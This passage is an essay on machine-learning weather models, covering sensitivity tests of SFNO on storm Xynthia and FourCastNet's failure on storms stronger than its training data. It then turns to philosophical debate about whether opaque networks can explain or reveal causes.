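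Baño-Medina and colleagues had a physics-based result to compare with. In 2014, James Doyle and colleagues had worked backwards through a physics-based model to calculate how small changes to the weather on 26 February would have affected Xynthia's winds a day and a half later. Baño-Medina and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with SFNO. It took only minutes because the method that trains a network can also trace a result back to its inputs.

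The two sensitivity maps were very similar. Both showed the strongest sensitivity in a narrow band of moist air that ran from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in this band, and less on either side of it, would have made the winds over the Bay of Biscay stronger. The researchers then changed SFNO's starting conditions in this way, by amounts no larger than typical measurement errors. This raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 in places, and the opposite changes lowered it by as much. Where the original forecast had a wind of 20 metres per second, an extra 70 would raise it to about 23. Making the same changes 20 degrees further west had almost no effect.

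This supports the counterfactual that Xynthia itself, and not just the forecast storm, would have been stronger with a little more moisture in that band. But the two models are less independent than they seem, because SFNO learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that fills the gaps between observations with physics-based forecasts. SFNO may have learned some of the links between moisture and wind from the physics in those forecasts.

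SFNO also gave some results that should not be trusted. It linked near-surface winds to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. It also relied heavily on *geopotential*, which is closely related to the height of a given pressure level. In a physics-based model, geopotential follows from other quantities, but in SFNO it is a separate input. Its strong influence partly hid that of moisture and temperature, and sea-level pressure responded less than it had in the physics-based model. SFNO could therefore underestimate how much of Xynthia's strength was due to moisture alone.

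Another limit is the model's response to very small changes. In a chaotic atmosphere, even a tiny disturbance eventually leads to different weather (the butterfly effect). Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't show this effect. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) finds that the network strongly damps small random changes in its very first step, probably because it compresses the input into far fewer numbers. So we can't use the model to estimate how long a passing breeze would take to change the forecast, though we can use it to test what would happen if a hurricane lost its moisture.

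### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasters most need reliable predictions of the worst storms, which are also the rarest in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how a network handles such storms when it was trained without them. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, five on each of five sets of data. One set was complete, and another excluded every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 or above. A third set was equally small but kept all the strong storms, to check whether having less data was itself a problem. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

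Hurricane Lee of 2023 was one of these. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Networks trained without strong storms first predicted that Lee would weaken, and their five-day forecasts never went below 980 hPa. Across all 20 storms, their forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken.

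This did not show up in standard test scores. All the networks did about equally well on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have had no reason to doubt a prediction of a moderate hurricane.

The experiment explains the failure without anyone reading a weight. The networks had the same design and differed only in their training data, and the equally small third set rules out the amount of data as the cause. So the missing storms are what made the difference. Sun and colleagues also considered a different explanation, that the networks failed because they had not learned the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, the forces on the circling air nearly cancel:

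g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude and the earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second at a distance of 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20 degrees north, the pressure surface must rise outwards by about 5 metres per kilometre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the networks' storms broke this rule. But the networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly as the others and still predicted Category 5 storms much better, so breaking the rule can't explain why one group succeeded and the other failed.

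It does show that a forecast can get a storm's pressure right but give winds that don't fit that pressure. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found something similar in forecasts of the storms that hit Britain in February 2020. Two learned models predicted surface winds at least as well as ECMWF's average forecast, but their errors in physically linked quantities were less closely related than the physics-based model's. So even a learned model that forecasts well may be unreliable on how a lower central pressure would have changed the winds.

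The networks did better when their training data included similar storms from elsewhere. Some were trained without strong storms from the western Pacific but with strong storms from other oceans. They predicted that all 13 strong Pacific storms in the test would intensify, and for 3 of them they did about as well as networks trained on everything. Strong storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but including them didn't help, probably because different processes drive them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines whether the same kind of learning helps with Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that it does.

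In Woodward's terms, what the networks learned about cyclones is invariant under a change of ocean but not under an increase in strength beyond the training data. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an older network that takes little compute to train, but they expect the result to hold for other networks that learn the same way. DeepMind's success with hurricanes doesn't contradict this, because its model learned from thousands of real cyclones, including the strongest on record. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reaches the conclusion in its title for events that exceed the record.

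This matters when people use models to imagine storms that have never happened. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would have turned it west into the United States, as Sandy did in 2012. They found some, and the resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. If the model is right, a disaster was possible from conditions very close to the real ones. But a search like this accepts any starting conditions that give the desired result, including ones that work only because of a flaw in the model. Running the same starting conditions through a physics-based model would be a good check.

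### Is opacity the problem?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that we can use a model to understand the world without seeing how the model works. Our understanding is limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. To explain real segregation with this model, we need evidence that people choose homes in that way, but we don't need to know how the model is programmed.

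The tests of learned weather models support part of this. The forecasts for Lee were hard to trust because evidence about storms of that strength was lacking, and printing the model's weights would not have supplied it. Alet and colleagues also learned something about real storms without looking inside their network. Meteorologists had thought predicting a cyclone's strength requires very detailed data about its core. The network predicts strength well from data on a grid of about 28 kilometres, so coarse data must contain more information about it than people had realised.

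But this doesn't tell us what the information is, or why any particular cyclone grew strong. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, make the same objection using AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Much evidence links its predictions to real proteins, but that evidence doesn't show how a protein folds. In reply to Sullivan, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart distinguished understanding a subject, which includes knowing which things occur together, from understanding why something happens. They accept that opaque networks can help with the first but deny that a network alone provides the second.

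Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out what it would take for a scientist who has only trained a network and run it to understand why the predicted event happens:

- There must be an explanation in the network, which means that its calculation amounts to an argument from laws, causes or mechanisms, without irrelevant information.
- The explanation must be correct, at least in its main points.
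- The scientist must accept it.
- The scientist must be able to reason with it, for example about what would happen in slightly different conditions.
- The scientist must have good grounds for accepting it.

Beisbart argues that, without further investigation, a scientist using a weather network can say only that today's weather was such and such, that tomorrow's depends on today's in the way the network calculates, and that a storm is therefore coming. The second premise may contain a law or a mechanism, but nobody can tell. So the scientist has no explanation to accept or reason with, even if the network has a long record of good forecasts.

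Beisbart thinks that physics-based simulations are in a better position because their programmers put in the Navier-Stokes equations, which also explain many other flows. This advantage mostly helps with the first two conditions. A forecaster who has to rerun the simulation to find out what a drier atmosphere would have done meets the condition about reasoning no better than a user of SFNO does. Beisbart considers whether running the network could count as reasoning, and replies that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together. The same reply seems to apply to a simulation. Meteorologists usually explain hurricanes with a short account of warm water, rising moist air and the heat that vapour releases as it condenses, and they can reason with that account without a computer.

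Looking inside a network could help to meet the first condition. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) compares features inside GraphCast, another of DeepMind's weather networks, with the position, strength and pressure structure of cyclones. Beisbart argues that finding such a feature is not enough, because the network must also use it to make its predictions. Testing this requires changing the feature and seeing whether the predictions change, and work on small networks has shown that many different interpretations of a network can pass such tests.

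Boge and Mosig think it can be enough to know which information a network relies on, and doubt that people need to know how it works in general. Researchers can sometimes, they think, identify that information from the data alone. Particle physicists removed certain physical information from the data they gave a network, and its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using the information, though not how. The work with cyclones is similar. In both cases the researchers learned what the network's success depended on, but still needed physics to say what the particles or the storms depend on.

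### From a prediction to a cause

If a network's inputs include the causes of a storm, it may be possible to extract an explanation of the storm from it. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman considers methods that look for a small set of equations with the same pattern of dependence as a large network, including the causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues use. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, researchers found equations with at most two intermediate variables that matched the model's behaviour in 85% of tests on a simple task about prices.

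Buijsman regards such equations as candidate explanations of the world, because they can describe the network correctly and still be wrong about the events it predicts. A well-known network estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia, and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Equations extracted from this network would correctly show that asthma lowers its risk estimate. A doctor who took them as an explanation of why patients die or survive might send patients with asthma home.

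The network was also right about the hospital in one respect, since having asthma may really have improved a patient's chances as long as doctors gave every patient with asthma extra care. But that relationship would end as soon as the doctors changed their practice, so it isn't invariant under the change that someone would use the network to decide whether to make.

Adding intensive care to the inputs may help, but Buijsman doesn't think it is enough, because an ordinary predictive network contains nothing about how its inputs affect one another. Special methods such as *double machine learning* can do better. It trains one network to predict the outcome from the background factors and another to predict who gets the treatment from the same factors. It then compares the parts of the outcome and treatment that the networks didn't predict, which removes the influence of the background factors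 on both. Someone still has to decide beforehand which factors those are and which way the causes run. Networks designed to learn the direction of causes from data often get it wrong. In 100 runs of one such method, a true causal link appeared in the right direction 54 times and reversed 35 times.

SFNO's dependence on geopotential poses the same kind of problem. Geopotential, temperature and moisture vary together in past weather, so a network can forecast well by relying on one of them even if another drives the storm. Hakim and Masanam suggest using learned models to try many ideas quickly, then testing the promising ones in physics-based models. For Xynthia, the band of moist air has passed such a test. The link between the upper atmosphere and the surface winds has yet to pass one, but a meteorologist could change the same upper-level conditions in a physics-based model and see whether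 the winds over the Bay of Biscay respond. If they don't, the link helps explain SFNO's forecast but not the storm.
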